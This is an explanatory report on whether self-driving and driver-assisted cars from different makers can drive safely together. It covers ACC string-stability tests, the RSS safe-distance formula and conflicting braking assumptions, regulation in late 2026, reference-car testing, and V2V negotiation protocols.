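The European Commission's research center has published the most data on lines of mixed-brand cars. *openACC* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of tests from 2018 and 2019 with 11 commercial ACC systems, on Italian motorways and a Swedish test track. On one motorway trip, the line included a Kia, a Mitsubishi, a Ford, a Volkswagen and a Peugeot. On their shortest settings, the cars kept time gaps ranging from 1.1 seconds for the Kia and the Peugeot to 1.5 for the Mitsubishi. Estimated response times across the tests ranged from 1.6 seconds for a Hyundai to 2.6 for a BMW.

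When the lead car changed speed, the ACC cars amplified the change as it passed down the line, while human drivers in a similar line absorbed it. Makridis and colleagues suggest that attentive drivers look several cars ahead, whereas ACC systems can detect only one, or two at most. The researchers had tried longer gaps on the motorway, but other drivers kept cutting in. Manufacturers also have a reason to keep gaps short, since customers may dislike a car that often lets others cut in.

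A Dutch test on public roads had similar results. Korbmacher and colleagues report that seven cars with ACC and lane centering drove almost 500 km together, and that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. The seven cars came from four manufacturers, according to *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021).

Ciuffo and colleagues ran the most thorough mixed-brand test themselves, in October 2019. Ten cars from seven brands followed a lead car at a Hungarian proving ground, at 30 to 60 km/h. On a nearly flat circular track, the researchers tried four vehicle orders and measured how far each car's speed dropped when the lead car braked. The median results depended on the gap setting:

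- **Short:** the dip more than doubled between the first follower and the last.
- **Medium:** it stayed about the same.
- **Long:** it shrank by almost half.

With all ten followers in line, doubling takes an average gain of only 1.08 per car, which a passenger would hardly notice.

Long gaps didn't solve the problem on a second track with hills and curves, where the lead car held a steady speed and the road caused the disturbances. Drops in speed grew from car to car on every gap setting, though least with long gaps. In one run with short gaps, the first car slowed to 26 km/h at the foot of a slope and the last slowed to almost 10 km/h.

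A Toyota RAV4 seemed to damp disturbances on both tracks and on every setting. A Mercedes GLE and a Mazda 3 seemed to cause most of the growth in disturbances on the hilly track when the gaps were long. Ciuffo and colleagues reasonably warn that the cars' positions in the line may explain these results, since ten cars can line up in 3.6 million orders and the researchers tried only a handful. But the Toyota's result weakens their conclusion that the findings hold for ACC in general, regardless of how each manufacturer implemented it.

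Tests on the hilly track also mixed the settings, with one or two cars in the middle of the line on the longest gap and the rest on the shortest. Speed dips grew slightly less than when every car used a short gap. At the higher speeds, more cars per hour got through after a slowdown than when all the cars used the same setting. Traffic was steadiest when every car used a long gap, but the fewest cars per hour got through.

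### What newer studies add

All these tests used cars from model years 2015 to 2019, so the results apply to ACC systems of that time. Manufacturers may have improved their systems since, but most of the recent research still relies on these measurements.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, recorded 25 human drivers following one another in the Chinese city of Hefei. Small changes in speed died out along the line. For comparison, they simulated a line of ACC cars, because no large dataset of such lines in everyday traffic exists. The simulation, based on earlier measurements by Gunter's team, produced six waves of slow traffic. Zhou and colleagues think that variability in human driving helps to damp disturbances and that identical responses amplify them.

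That would be good news for mixed fleets, but there is little evidence for it. The simulated cars were identical, so the comparison can't separate the effect of uniformity from that of a badly tuned controller. The ten cars in Hungary came from seven brands and still amplified disturbances when their gaps were short. Variety among human drivers doesn't always prevent jams either. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which 22 people driving on a circular track produced a jam without any obstacle.

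Brands differ considerably. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, fitted a driving formula to recordings of human drivers and cars using adaptive cruise control (ACC). Two individual cars could differ more than the average ACC car and the average human did. Some ACC cars had a fitted standstill distance of 15 to 20 meters, while for most people it was under 5 meters.

Electric cars may drive more smoothly. Geffen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles*, reanalyzed the openACC data and found over 85% fewer critical safety events when the following car was electric. However, only 57 of their pairs had a combustion follower, compared with 269 that had an electric one. Ciuffo and colleagues, whose tests are part of the same database, saw no difference in string stability between electric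 and combustion cars. Both findings could be true, because a car can drive smoothly most of the time and still pass on a slightly bigger dip in speed than it received.

### Truck makers that cooperated

Truck platooning is an example of what manufacturers can do if they agree in advance. The trucks follow each other closely and exchange radio messages, so a truck can learn that the one ahead is braking without waiting for its own sensors to detect it. In June 2018, Europe's major truck makers began ENSEMBLE, a joint project with European Union funding, to make platooning work across brands. They agreed on a common secure protocol for the messages, according to Truck Locator's *IVECO Takes Further Step Towards Connected & Autonomous Driving* (2022).

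The partners in a project led by TNO, a Dutch research organization, first held nine test sessions with two to four trucks each, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe*. In September 2021, trucks from seven manufacturers drove near Barcelona as one coordinated platoon for the first time, according to TNO's *Safer European roads thanks to breakthrough in truck platooning* (2021). The partners concluded that platooning as a support function was technically feasible.

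Making the trucks compatible took more than three years, public money and a shared specification. The robotaxi companies in Austin have no comparable project, so the trucks are better evidence that rivals can build compatible systems than that they will do so without such a project. The technology also doesn't need unusually small gaps between trucks to be useful. At least 15% of trucks already drive within the distance that the support function uses, according to ENSEMBLE's *Multibrand Truck Platooning* (2022).

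### What carries over to driverless cars

Like an ACC car, a driverless car has to keep a distance from the car ahead and needs time to perceive, plan and brake, so the arithmetic of gains applies to it too, although its gains may be very different. Autoware, the open-source system with a median headway of 8.5 seconds, has far more room to absorb a slowdown than any of the ACC cars. But a lane of these cars could carry at most about 420 an hour, while the Hungarian line carried about 2,000 on its shortest setting.

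Chain reactions can also happen in mixed fleets of self-driving cars, and they are easy to miss because a car that amplifies a disturbance endangers the cars behind it more than itself. In a five-car line on the Swedish track, the time to collision got shorter toward the back. The last car still had 4 seconds, which is safe, but Makridis and colleagues expected high collision risks in a longer line, even if the first car braked very gently. If a crash happened ten cars back, the company whose car amplified the disturbance might find no sign of it in its records. Safe-distance formulas don't necessarily prevent this, since they check whether a car can stop in time, not whether it brakes harder than the car ahead.

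Measurements of real driverless cars are scarce. Elayan and Kontar used the Washington recordings to calculate a gain for the first vehicle behind each automated car, but most of their lines had only two vehicles, so they couldn't follow a disturbance any further.

The ACC figures are a poor forecast for robotaxis because city traffic lights break up long lines and most of the cars around a robotaxi still have human drivers. Better software could also help. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) found in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* that monitoring two vehicles ahead by radar is enough for string stability in a wide range of situations, without any radio link. However, drivers or automatic emergency brakes stepped in several times during the Hungarian tests to prevent possible crashes, and a robotaxi has no driver to do that.

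ACC can't show how cars negotiate priority, because in a line of traffic the car behind always gives way to the car in front. Manufacturers can work on string stability independently, since a line of cars with gains of 1 or less is stable in any order. They can't do the same for priority, because a convention works only among cars that share it.

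## Can safety rules hold when each company sets its own numbers?

A company can choose its cars' following distance, but whether that distance is safe depends on how hard the car ahead might brake, which another company decides in a mixed fleet. Formal safety rules express such dependencies as formulas that engineers can use to prove that cars won't collide. The proofs hold only if the companies' numbers are compatible, and the law mostly lets each company choose its own.

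*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced the best-known set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They wanted to prove safety mathematically because they thought test mileage could never be enough. If society demanded at most one fatal accident caused by a self-driving car per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it met this target. It would have to start again after any change to its planning software. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that distance.

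### The following-distance rule

RSS formalizes five common-sense rules. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, insist on the right of way, or ignore the possibility of hidden road users, and should avoid any crash that they can avoid without causing another. The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe distance between two cars traveling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

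- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

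Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 6 m/s² or more. Its developers assume that no car ahead will brake harder than 6 m/s². The formula gives

10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 33.33 = 13.7 meters

The situation counts as dangerous once the distance falls below d, and both cars must then make what RSS calls the proper response. The rear car may accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped too close, it must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

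The proof that this prevents collisions works by induction. Two cars start at a safe distance and can't collide without first passing through a dangerous moment. The formula leaves just enough room at that moment for the proper response to end without contact. The cars are then either safe again or at a standstill, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to sideways movement and junctions, and conclude that no cars will collide if every car complies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for following distances with KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems.

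RSS lets a car consider every other car separately. The rules set a limit on the car's acceleration for each dangerous neighbor, and the car follows the strictest limit. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up for one approaching from behind, a requirement that could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead. Without such a property, paths chosen separately can conflict, as they did in the CoSafe experiments.

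The no-collision result depends on several assumptions:

- Each car can really brake by b_min, even on a wet road.
- No car ahead brakes harder than b_max.
- Each car detects the others and measures their positions and speeds accurately enough. RSS treats errors in perception separately.
- All the cars comply.

A human driver can violate the last assumption by not paying attention, and two self-driving car companies can violate the second assumption even if each follows the formula exactly.

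### Two companies, two numbers

Suppose company A made the rear car in the example above, and company B made the car in front. Company B's engineers let their cars brake at up to 8 m/s², and they use 8 as b_max in their own calculations. With that number, company A's car would need

10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22.0 meters

The rear car has a gap of only 13.7 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does only the minimum its own rules require, they collide after 2.3 seconds, with the rear car travelling about 31 km/h faster than the front car. The pair is unsafe even though each company followed the formula with its own numbers.

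This worst case assumes that the rear car accelerates until it responds and then brakes no harder than it has to. To stop in time, it would need to brake at about 7.8 m/s². Many cars can do that on a dry road, but a third car that also assumed the car ahead would brake at no more than 6 m/s² might then hit the second.

The obvious remedy is for every company to assume very hard braking, but this takes up a lot of road. The table keeps the rear car's other numbers the same and assumes that each car is 5 meters long:

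| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Safe distance at 20 m/s | Time gap | Most cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 13.7 m | 0.7 s | 3,860 |
| 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 s | 2,670 |
| 10 m/s² | 27.0 m | 1.4 s | 2,250 |
| No limit | 47.0 m | 2.4 s | 1,380 |

In the last row, the car treats the one ahead as if it were standing still. A company that assumes gentle braking can keep shorter gaps, so fewer drivers will cut in ahead of its cars. The passengers of the car in front share the added risk, though they had no say in the choice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as separating acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and stresses that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. If the numbers are private, each company decides for itself where that line falls.

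Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulation should set the numbers. They also suggested separate values for robotic and human drivers, and for wet or icy roads. Companies would therefore need a shared table of values rather than a single b_max, and a shared test for when a road counts as wet.

Companies' numbers can also conflict at junctions. Under RSS, a car without priority may still pull out if the car on the main road can stop in time. Suppose the main-road car is traveling at 20 m/s and the car pulling out is barely moving. If the developers of the car pulling out assume that the other car will respond in 0.5 seconds and brake at 6 m/s², the required gap is 47 meters. But the main-road car's developers may have promised only a 1-second response and braking of 4 m/s², which would require 81.5 meters. At 60 meters, the software in the car pulling out classifies the maneuver as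 safe, while the main-road car's software classifies it as dangerous.

### What IEEE 2846 settles

An industry standard could provide shared numbers. IEEE 2846-2022, from the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions behind safety models such as RSS. It lists which movements by other road users a developer must treat as reasonably foreseeable, such as how hard a car ahead might brake.

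The standard makes companies consider the same questions but does not set the answers. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), it contains only a minimum set of assumptions about movement and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) followed the standard in four traffic scenarios and had to take the numerical bounds from recordings of real traffic. Two companies that did this in different cities, or that disagreed about how rare an event must be before they can ignore it, would get different bounds.

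The standard also covers only what other road users may do, not what they may reasonably expect of the self-driving car. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a framework for those expectations. In the braking example, IEEE 2846 would require company A to choose a braking value for the car ahead, but it wouldn't require company B to keep its cars within that value. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, point out that the standard doesn't prescribe how the self-driving car itself should behave, and doesn't guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with each other.

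### Safe but stuck

Even when all cars use identical numbers, RSS doesn't guarantee that they can keep moving. If two cars meet head-on in a narrow street, RSS requires both to brake to a full stop. Each may then stay where it is or back away, but neither has to move, so they could block each other indefinitely without breaking a rule. Car-by-car safety layers caused deadlocks in simulation for a similar reason. To get past each other, the two cars in the street need a shared convention as well as safe distances.

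Assume-guarantee methods, which come from software engineering, spell out what each car relies on the others to do. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) defines a profile as a pair (A, G), where A is the behavior a car assumes of its surroundings and G is how the car must behave as long as those assumptions hold. In the braking example, company A assumes that other cars brake at no more than 6 m/s², but company B guarantees only that its cars won't exceed 8, so comparing their profiles reveals the mismatch. Companies could check each other for this particular problem without revealing any code if each published two numbers, the hardest its cars will brake and the hardest it assumes others will.

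To get progress as well, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, designed a complete protocol. Their cars move on a grid in discrete time steps:

1. Cars traveling in the same direction on a road take turns, and those further ahead choose first.
2. Each car uses a ranked list of ten rules to select the action it wants to take.
3. If a lane change would conflict with what another car intends, the car may send it a request. Each car has a token count that its neighbors can check, and the tokens help settle who has priority.
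4. A car that loses takes a less desirable action. It must always leave enough room to brake to a stop safely.

Cai and colleagues prove that cars never collide, however heavy the traffic, and that every car makes progress when traffic is sparse. The second result needs a limit on traffic because giving a car priority doesn't help if it has no space to move into. For example, if cars fill all four streets around a block, and the first car in each street is waiting to enter the next, none of them can move.

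Both proofs require every car to follow the protocol. They also assume that all the cars belong to one class with the same basic abilities, that each car knows the intentions of others nearby, and that traffic lights control every junction. Cai and colleagues expect the method to extend easily to other types of car, but rival robotaxis today don't share their intentions. Li and colleagues add that developers have to agree on such a protocol before they deploy their cars, so it doesn't suit existing road users such as human drivers.

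A requirement to make progress can also depend on a condition that fails when the requirement matters. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) considers a vehicle that has to keep its distance and also keep moving. To meet the second requirement, the car must repeatedly travel at some minimum speed with no warning or emergency in effect. This is possible only if the road keeps clearing. In a standoff it doesn't, so a car could satisfy a contract that requires progress only "whenever the road keeps clearing" without ever moving.

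### What the law requires in late 2026

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum approved two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Countries in that agreement are expected to start a process to adopt the regulation, but they can decline if they explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

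The other text is UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the regulation on July 30. It will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice.

Neither text works like RSS. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm, quotes the draft technical regulation's requirement that an ADS's driving behavior "shall not cause a collision", but finds no quantitative performance requirements in it. Instead, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is free of unreasonable risk. It must also run a safety management system and report on how its cars perform in service. Both texts rely more on these processes than on strict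 tests with pass marks, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark, without favoring any one approach. Company A could therefore argue that a careful driver expects braking of 6 m/s², and company B could argue that a careful driver is ready for 8 m/s². Each argument may be reasonable on its own.

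It is possible that nobody will ever compare the companies' numbers. Under the 1958 agreement, one country's authority could approve company A's cars and another's could approve company B's, and both companies' cars could then operate in a third country that had examined neither safety case. That country could still learn of problems from reports on cars in service, but only after the two companies' cars had encountered each other on the road. An authority that approved both companies' cars would be better placed to find mismatches, provided that it looked for them.

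The UN regulation touches on progress through a requirement about "unreasonable disruption" to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a British proposal from April to clarify that requirement. Under the proposal, a car could join from a ramp or wait to make a turn even if others had to adjust their speed. This leaves room for both assertive and cautious policies, which is sensible for a general rule, but it doesn't specify which of two cars should back up when one must.

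Some of this may change. China's representative said China was writing a more detailed national regulation based on the UN draft. In October, the working group was also reviewing a list of topics for a second phase of work from 2026 to 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

The European Union's own approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, include parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use in their assessments. They bring companies closer to shared numbers than a safety case alone would. But these parameters describe situations that a car must handle, and don't necessarily limit how hard it may brake in front of others.

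Britain is still drafting its standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to decide whether to allow a self-driving vehicle on public roads, according to the government's consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft contains ten principles and aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on September 9. The government also plans to use the principles in yearly evaluations of how the self-driving fleet performs, and expects to have the full framework in place by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). These evaluations could be useful for mixed fleets because they would cover cars on the streets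 where those cars meet.

The United States had no federal regulation of automated driving behavior when Sidley reviewed the rules in March 2026. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment. Recent NHTSA proposals also concern equipment. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2026) would drop the requirement for a gear display in self-driving vehicles without manual controls. Vimal (2026) reports in *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* that another proposal would drop the requirement for hand and foot brake controls in vehicles built only for driverless use.

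Congress could change this. The US House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), introduced in February, would add safety standards for vehicles with automated driving systems. At the end of June, it was one of many proposals that might create a federal framework, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, so a limit on assumed braking would fit the American system better than a safety case would.

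### Does any approval test put two companies' cars together?

No public summary of the UN, EU or British rules mentions such a test, and the United States has no federal approval test for driving behavior. In existing tests, the other vehicles follow a script. Li and colleagues cite UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, which requires a car to handle a set of scripted cut-ins. Scripted cars have the same limits in these tests as in simulation.

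Testing every pair of companies' cars together would be expensive, and companies would have to share their software or lend each other cars. Li and colleagues propose a cheaper method in which a regulator publishes one or more reference cars and each company tests only against those. Choosing the pass mark is difficult because two cars that are each safe with the reference car can still crash with each other.

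Their example is a line of cars with equal speeds and equal gaps. Put numbers on it: the speed is 20 m/s, the gap is 16 meters, and every car responds in half a second. The reference car brakes at 7 m/s², company C's car at 8 and company D's at 6. If the leading car in each pair makes an emergency stop, the pair ends up as follows:

| Pair | Room left after both cars stop |
|---|---|
| Reference car behind a copy of itself | 6.0 m |
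| Reference car behind C | 2.4 m |
| D behind the reference car | 1.2 m |
| D behind C | Crash (2.3 m too little) |

Neither company's car collides with the reference car, whichever is in front. If avoiding a crash is enough to pass, both companies' cars go on sale, and D's cars can then run into C's.

Li and colleagues show how to fix this for braking. A company's car passes only if the reference car has at least as much room left when following it as when following a copy of itself. The same must hold when the company's car follows the reference car, unless the company's car could stop in time behind even the hardest-braking car possible. Here the threshold is 6.0 meters, and both C and D fail. All the cars that pass are safe with each other, including models built after the first ones were tested.

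A more demanding set of reference cars can let more designs pass. If the regulator adds a second reference car that brakes at 8 m/s², Company C's car now passes, because every other company has to prove that its car can follow one that brakes that hard. Company D's car still fails, but its engineers find out before it meets one of C's cars on the road. The regulator has in effect set b_max by choosing the reference cars.

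The method is harder to apply to priority. Li and colleagues simulated warehouse robots that differed only in which nearby positions they yielded to. Of 256 designs, 38 worked reliably with copies of themselves, but no group of more than five designs was mutually compatible. Some yielded to robots on their left and others to robots on their right, and mixing the two kinds inevitably led to collisions.

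The tests there recorded only whether the robots crashed or ran out of time. From that alone, no reliable test could approve any design unless the reference robots had already narrowed the choice to one compatible group. Recording the robots' full paths could help, just as recording the remaining distance helps with braking. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose good reference agents, and determining exactly which designs should pass is generally intractable. Two numbers completely describe a car in their braking example, but there is no such short description of how a driving policy behaves on a narrow street.

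## Would radio messages or shared conventions settle who goes first?

Two cars on a narrow street only need to agree on which goes first, so neither needs a full description of the other's driving policy. They could settle this by radio, using vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages or V2X messages, which also include roadside equipment. Or they could both follow a rule set in advance. Engineers have written standards for the messages, and some traffic laws contain such rules, but the standards and the laws each cover only part of the problem.

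### One meeting, four kinds of cooperation

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts cooperative driving into four classes in its document J3216. Suppose cars A and B belong to different companies and approach opposite ends of a 30-meter stretch with room for only one car.

In the first class, the cars share their status. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, summarizes this as "Here I am, and here is what I see." If a bend hides car B, car A can learn that B is coming and wait at its own end instead of meeting B halfway. But if both cars learn of each other at the same moment, both may wait.

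In the second class, the cars also share their intent. Car B announces that it plans to enter in 4 seconds, and so does car A. Both cars can now detect the conflict, but the messages don't determine which one should change its plan. If both change, they are waiting for each other again.

In the third class, the cars seek agreement. Car A proposes that it goes first and B waits, and B accepts, refuses or suggests something else. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) explains that, unlike in the second class, a car can propose a plan for the other car as well as announce its own. If B accepts, the order is settled. If both cars ask to go first at the same time, they still need a tie-breaker.

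In the fourth class, someone with authority tells B to wait. Road authorities may be able to direct any relevant road user, while a company's operations center directs only the cars under its control, according to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025). Waymo's center therefore couldn't order a Zoox to back up. This class also includes the roadside unit that Wang and colleagues built to override unsafe cars, and the roadside equipment in SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) that directs self-driving cars through a merge.

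### What a basic safety message leaves out

The most established V2V message only shares status. SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024), known as J2735, defines this "basic safety message", which a car typically broadcasts ten times a second. Every message contains:

- a counter, a temporary identifier and the time
- latitude, longitude and elevation, with their accuracy
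- speed, heading, acceleration and steering angle
- the state of the transmission and the brakes
- the size of the vehicle

The transmission field could help in a standoff because it can show that a car is in reverse before it starts to move. But no required field indicates who has priority or whether the sender will wait. Senders can add optional data, but McGurrin (2012), in *Vehicle Information Exchange Needs for Mobility Applications*, warned that manufacturers might not supply it. He also noted that the message covers only the car's present state and a few seconds of its past path.

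Position and speed do not fill this gap. Suppose car B is 20 meters from the narrow stretch and has slowed from 8 m/s to 5 m/s. It may be about to yield, and braking at 1.5 m/s² would stop it in 8.3 meters. Or it may have slowed because of the parked cars and be about to enter the narrow stretch, reaching it in 4 seconds. The latest message fits both explanations. Later messages will show what B does, but B may be waiting to find out what A does.

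The message is better suited to its original purpose of warning drivers. Iteris' *VS02*, part of a reference design for connected vehicles, lists the warnings it supports, such as alerts about sudden braking ahead or an oncoming car during a left turn. These alert a driver to a possible collision, but traffic rules or the drivers have to settle who gives way.

### Asking to go and offering to wait

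A newer standard, SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (J3186, 2023), defines messages that cars can use to share and coordinate maneuvers. The European standards body ETSI has studied a similar service. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) uses the European messages to let cars negotiate a cut-in, and describes the ETSI standard as still in progress.

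A car can start a negotiation either by requesting help with its own maneuver or by offering to help with another car's, according to ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024). On the narrow street, car A can ask to go first or offer to wait.

Whether a lost message is dangerous depends on the protocol's rules. Suppose car A asks to go first and B accepts, but the acceptance never arrives. B waits, and A waits too because it has received no reply. This wastes time but is safe. If the rule were instead that A may go unless B objects, a lost objection could put both cars in the narrow stretch. Computer scientists proved decades ago that no exchange over an unreliable channel can make both sides certain that they have agreed. A good protocol therefore has to fail in a way that leaves both cars waiting. ETSI's study suggests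 using the cars' ordinary status messages to check that each is doing its part after they agree.

If two cars ask to go first at the same time, each can send a random number to break the tie. A company might suspect that a rival's cars always send the winning number, but a cryptographic protocol can prevent this. Each car picks 0 or 1 and sends a sealed version that it can't change later. Then both reveal their choices, and car A goes first if they match and car B if they don't. Neither car can bias the result through its choice. A car that is about to lose could still go silent, so the protocol needs a penalty for that, and no car should move until its sensors confirm that the other has stopped.

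A car can also broadcast limits on its own motion, without negotiating. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) define intent as upper and lower bounds on a car's future speed and acceleration, and implemented such messages on commercially available radio units. Suppose B is 20 meters from its end of the narrow stretch and broadcasts that it will stay at or below 3 m/s for the next 6 seconds. It can travel at most 18 meters in that time, so it will still be outside. If A is 5 meters long and enters at 6 m/s, it needs 35/6, or about 5.8, seconds to clear the 30-meter stretch, so it can go. A needs no other information about B's driving policy, and anyone who recorded B's speed can check later whether it stayed under the limit.

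### Who has the radios?

When McGurrin wrote his report for the Department of Transportation, NHTSA planned to decide in 2013 whether to begin writing a rule requiring V2V radios. It proposed requiring them in all new cars and light trucks in January 2017 but withdrew the proposal in November 2023, leaving the decision to manufacturers.

By then, the preferred radio technology had also changed. The proposal centered on dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi. Its rival, cellular V2X, comes from mobile phone technology but also lets cars communicate directly, without a phone network. Neither kind of radio can receive the other's signals. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission gave 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for road safety to Wi-Fi and similar uses, and chose cellular V2X for the other 30. Its final rules, from November 2024, gave remaining DSRC users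 about two years to stop. J2735 messages can travel over either kind of radio, so the work on their content is still useful.

European Union governments rejected rules in 2019 that would have favored the Wi-Fi-based technology. Volkswagen still made it standard equipment, starting with the Golf it introduced that year. China backed cellular V2X, reserved frequencies for it in 2018 and picked 20 pilot cities in 2024 for a program to connect cars with roadside and cloud computers. Jiang and Gu (2026) write in *Mode 0* that Chinese standards already specify roadside units that combine sensors, radios and computers, that China has deployed these units at scale, and that US and European programs are moving in the same direction. Jiang and Gu want the units to have a larger role. The number of units doesn't show how many cars can use them.

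Waymo, Tesla and Zoox don't appear to have announced that their cars exchange messages with a rival's. They may still do so, but a company would have little reason to keep such an arrangement secret, and the accounts of the Austin standoffs mention no exchange. The companies can also argue that they don't need V2V, because their cars must already cope with human drivers whose cars have no V2V radio. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), the current edition of J3216, stresses that it isn't meant to suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

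Few private cars have radios, which is a serious obstacle because both cars in an encounter need one. If 10% of cars have compatible radios, both cars have one in only 1% of random encounters. If 50% have them, the share is 25%. Robotaxi companies are in a better position because each controls a whole fleet. If two companies equip all their cars and adopt the same protocol, they cover every encounter between their fleets. They could start in one city without waiting for a national mandate.

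### Late, lost and dishonest messages

Message delay matters less in a standoff than in a near miss. Jiang and Gu cite a maximum delay of 100 milliseconds for V2X messages in the international cellular standards, and 20 milliseconds for warnings just before a crash. At 30 km/h, a car travels 0.8 meters in 100 milliseconds. Two cars that have stopped facing each other can wait much longer for a reply. If two cars approach each other at 50 km/h and one suddenly turns across the other's path, they may not have time to exchange a request and a reply, though an early status message could still help.

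Crowded radio channels are a bigger concern. Jiang and Gu simulated a highway with as many cars sending safety messages as there were radio slots. When the cars chose their own slots using an idealized version of the standard method, 89.7% of messages reached the nearest receiver, compared with 99.3% when a roadside unit assigned the slots. When traffic arrived at random, the rates were a little under 89% with self-chosen slots and 98.6% with assigned ones.

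At the lower rate of 89.7%, a request and its reply both arrive about 80% of the time. If losses were independent, three attempts would raise the chance of success above 99%, in well under a second. But losses can cluster, because cars that have picked the same slot may keep it for several messages. Even so, lost messages alone are no reason to reject V2V for standoffs, as long as a car that gets no reply waits.

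Forged messages could do more damage. An attacker might report a car that doesn't exist to hold up a robotaxi, or falsely promise to wait. SAE International's message dictionary relies on a separate standard, IEEE 1609.2, for digital signatures. These let the receiver check that a message comes from a holder of a valid certificate, that nobody has altered it, and that the sender has permission to send that kind of message. But a signature can't show that the content is true, because a car with a faulty position sensor, or one that an attacker controls, can sign a false position.

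A car's own sensors are the natural safeguard against false radio messages. The car could slow down or wait because of a message alone, but enter a contested space only if its sensors also show that the way is clear. False messages could then cause delays but would be much less likely to cause crashes. This safeguard works best where the cars can detect each other, but V2V adds the most information at places like blind bends, where the sensors can't check the message.

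Companies may also have reasons to mislead each other. A car gains if the other car treats it as already committed to going, so a company could program its cars to announce a commitment whenever they meet another car. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending them. The messages can still help the cars coordinate, since both companies want to avoid a crash, but the exchange can also become a contest to claim priority first.

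Audits could catch this kind of cheating. Suppose a fair protocol gives each of two companies priority in half of the meetings where their cars are in equivalent positions. In 200 such meetings, each company should go first about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. One company would be very unlikely to go first 130 times by chance. An auditor would need to know which company sent each message, but the basic safety message carries only a temporary identifier, which helps protect private drivers from tracking. Robotaxis already display their company's name, so a permanent fleet identifier would reveal little that a bystander can't see, although it could make individual trips easier to trace.

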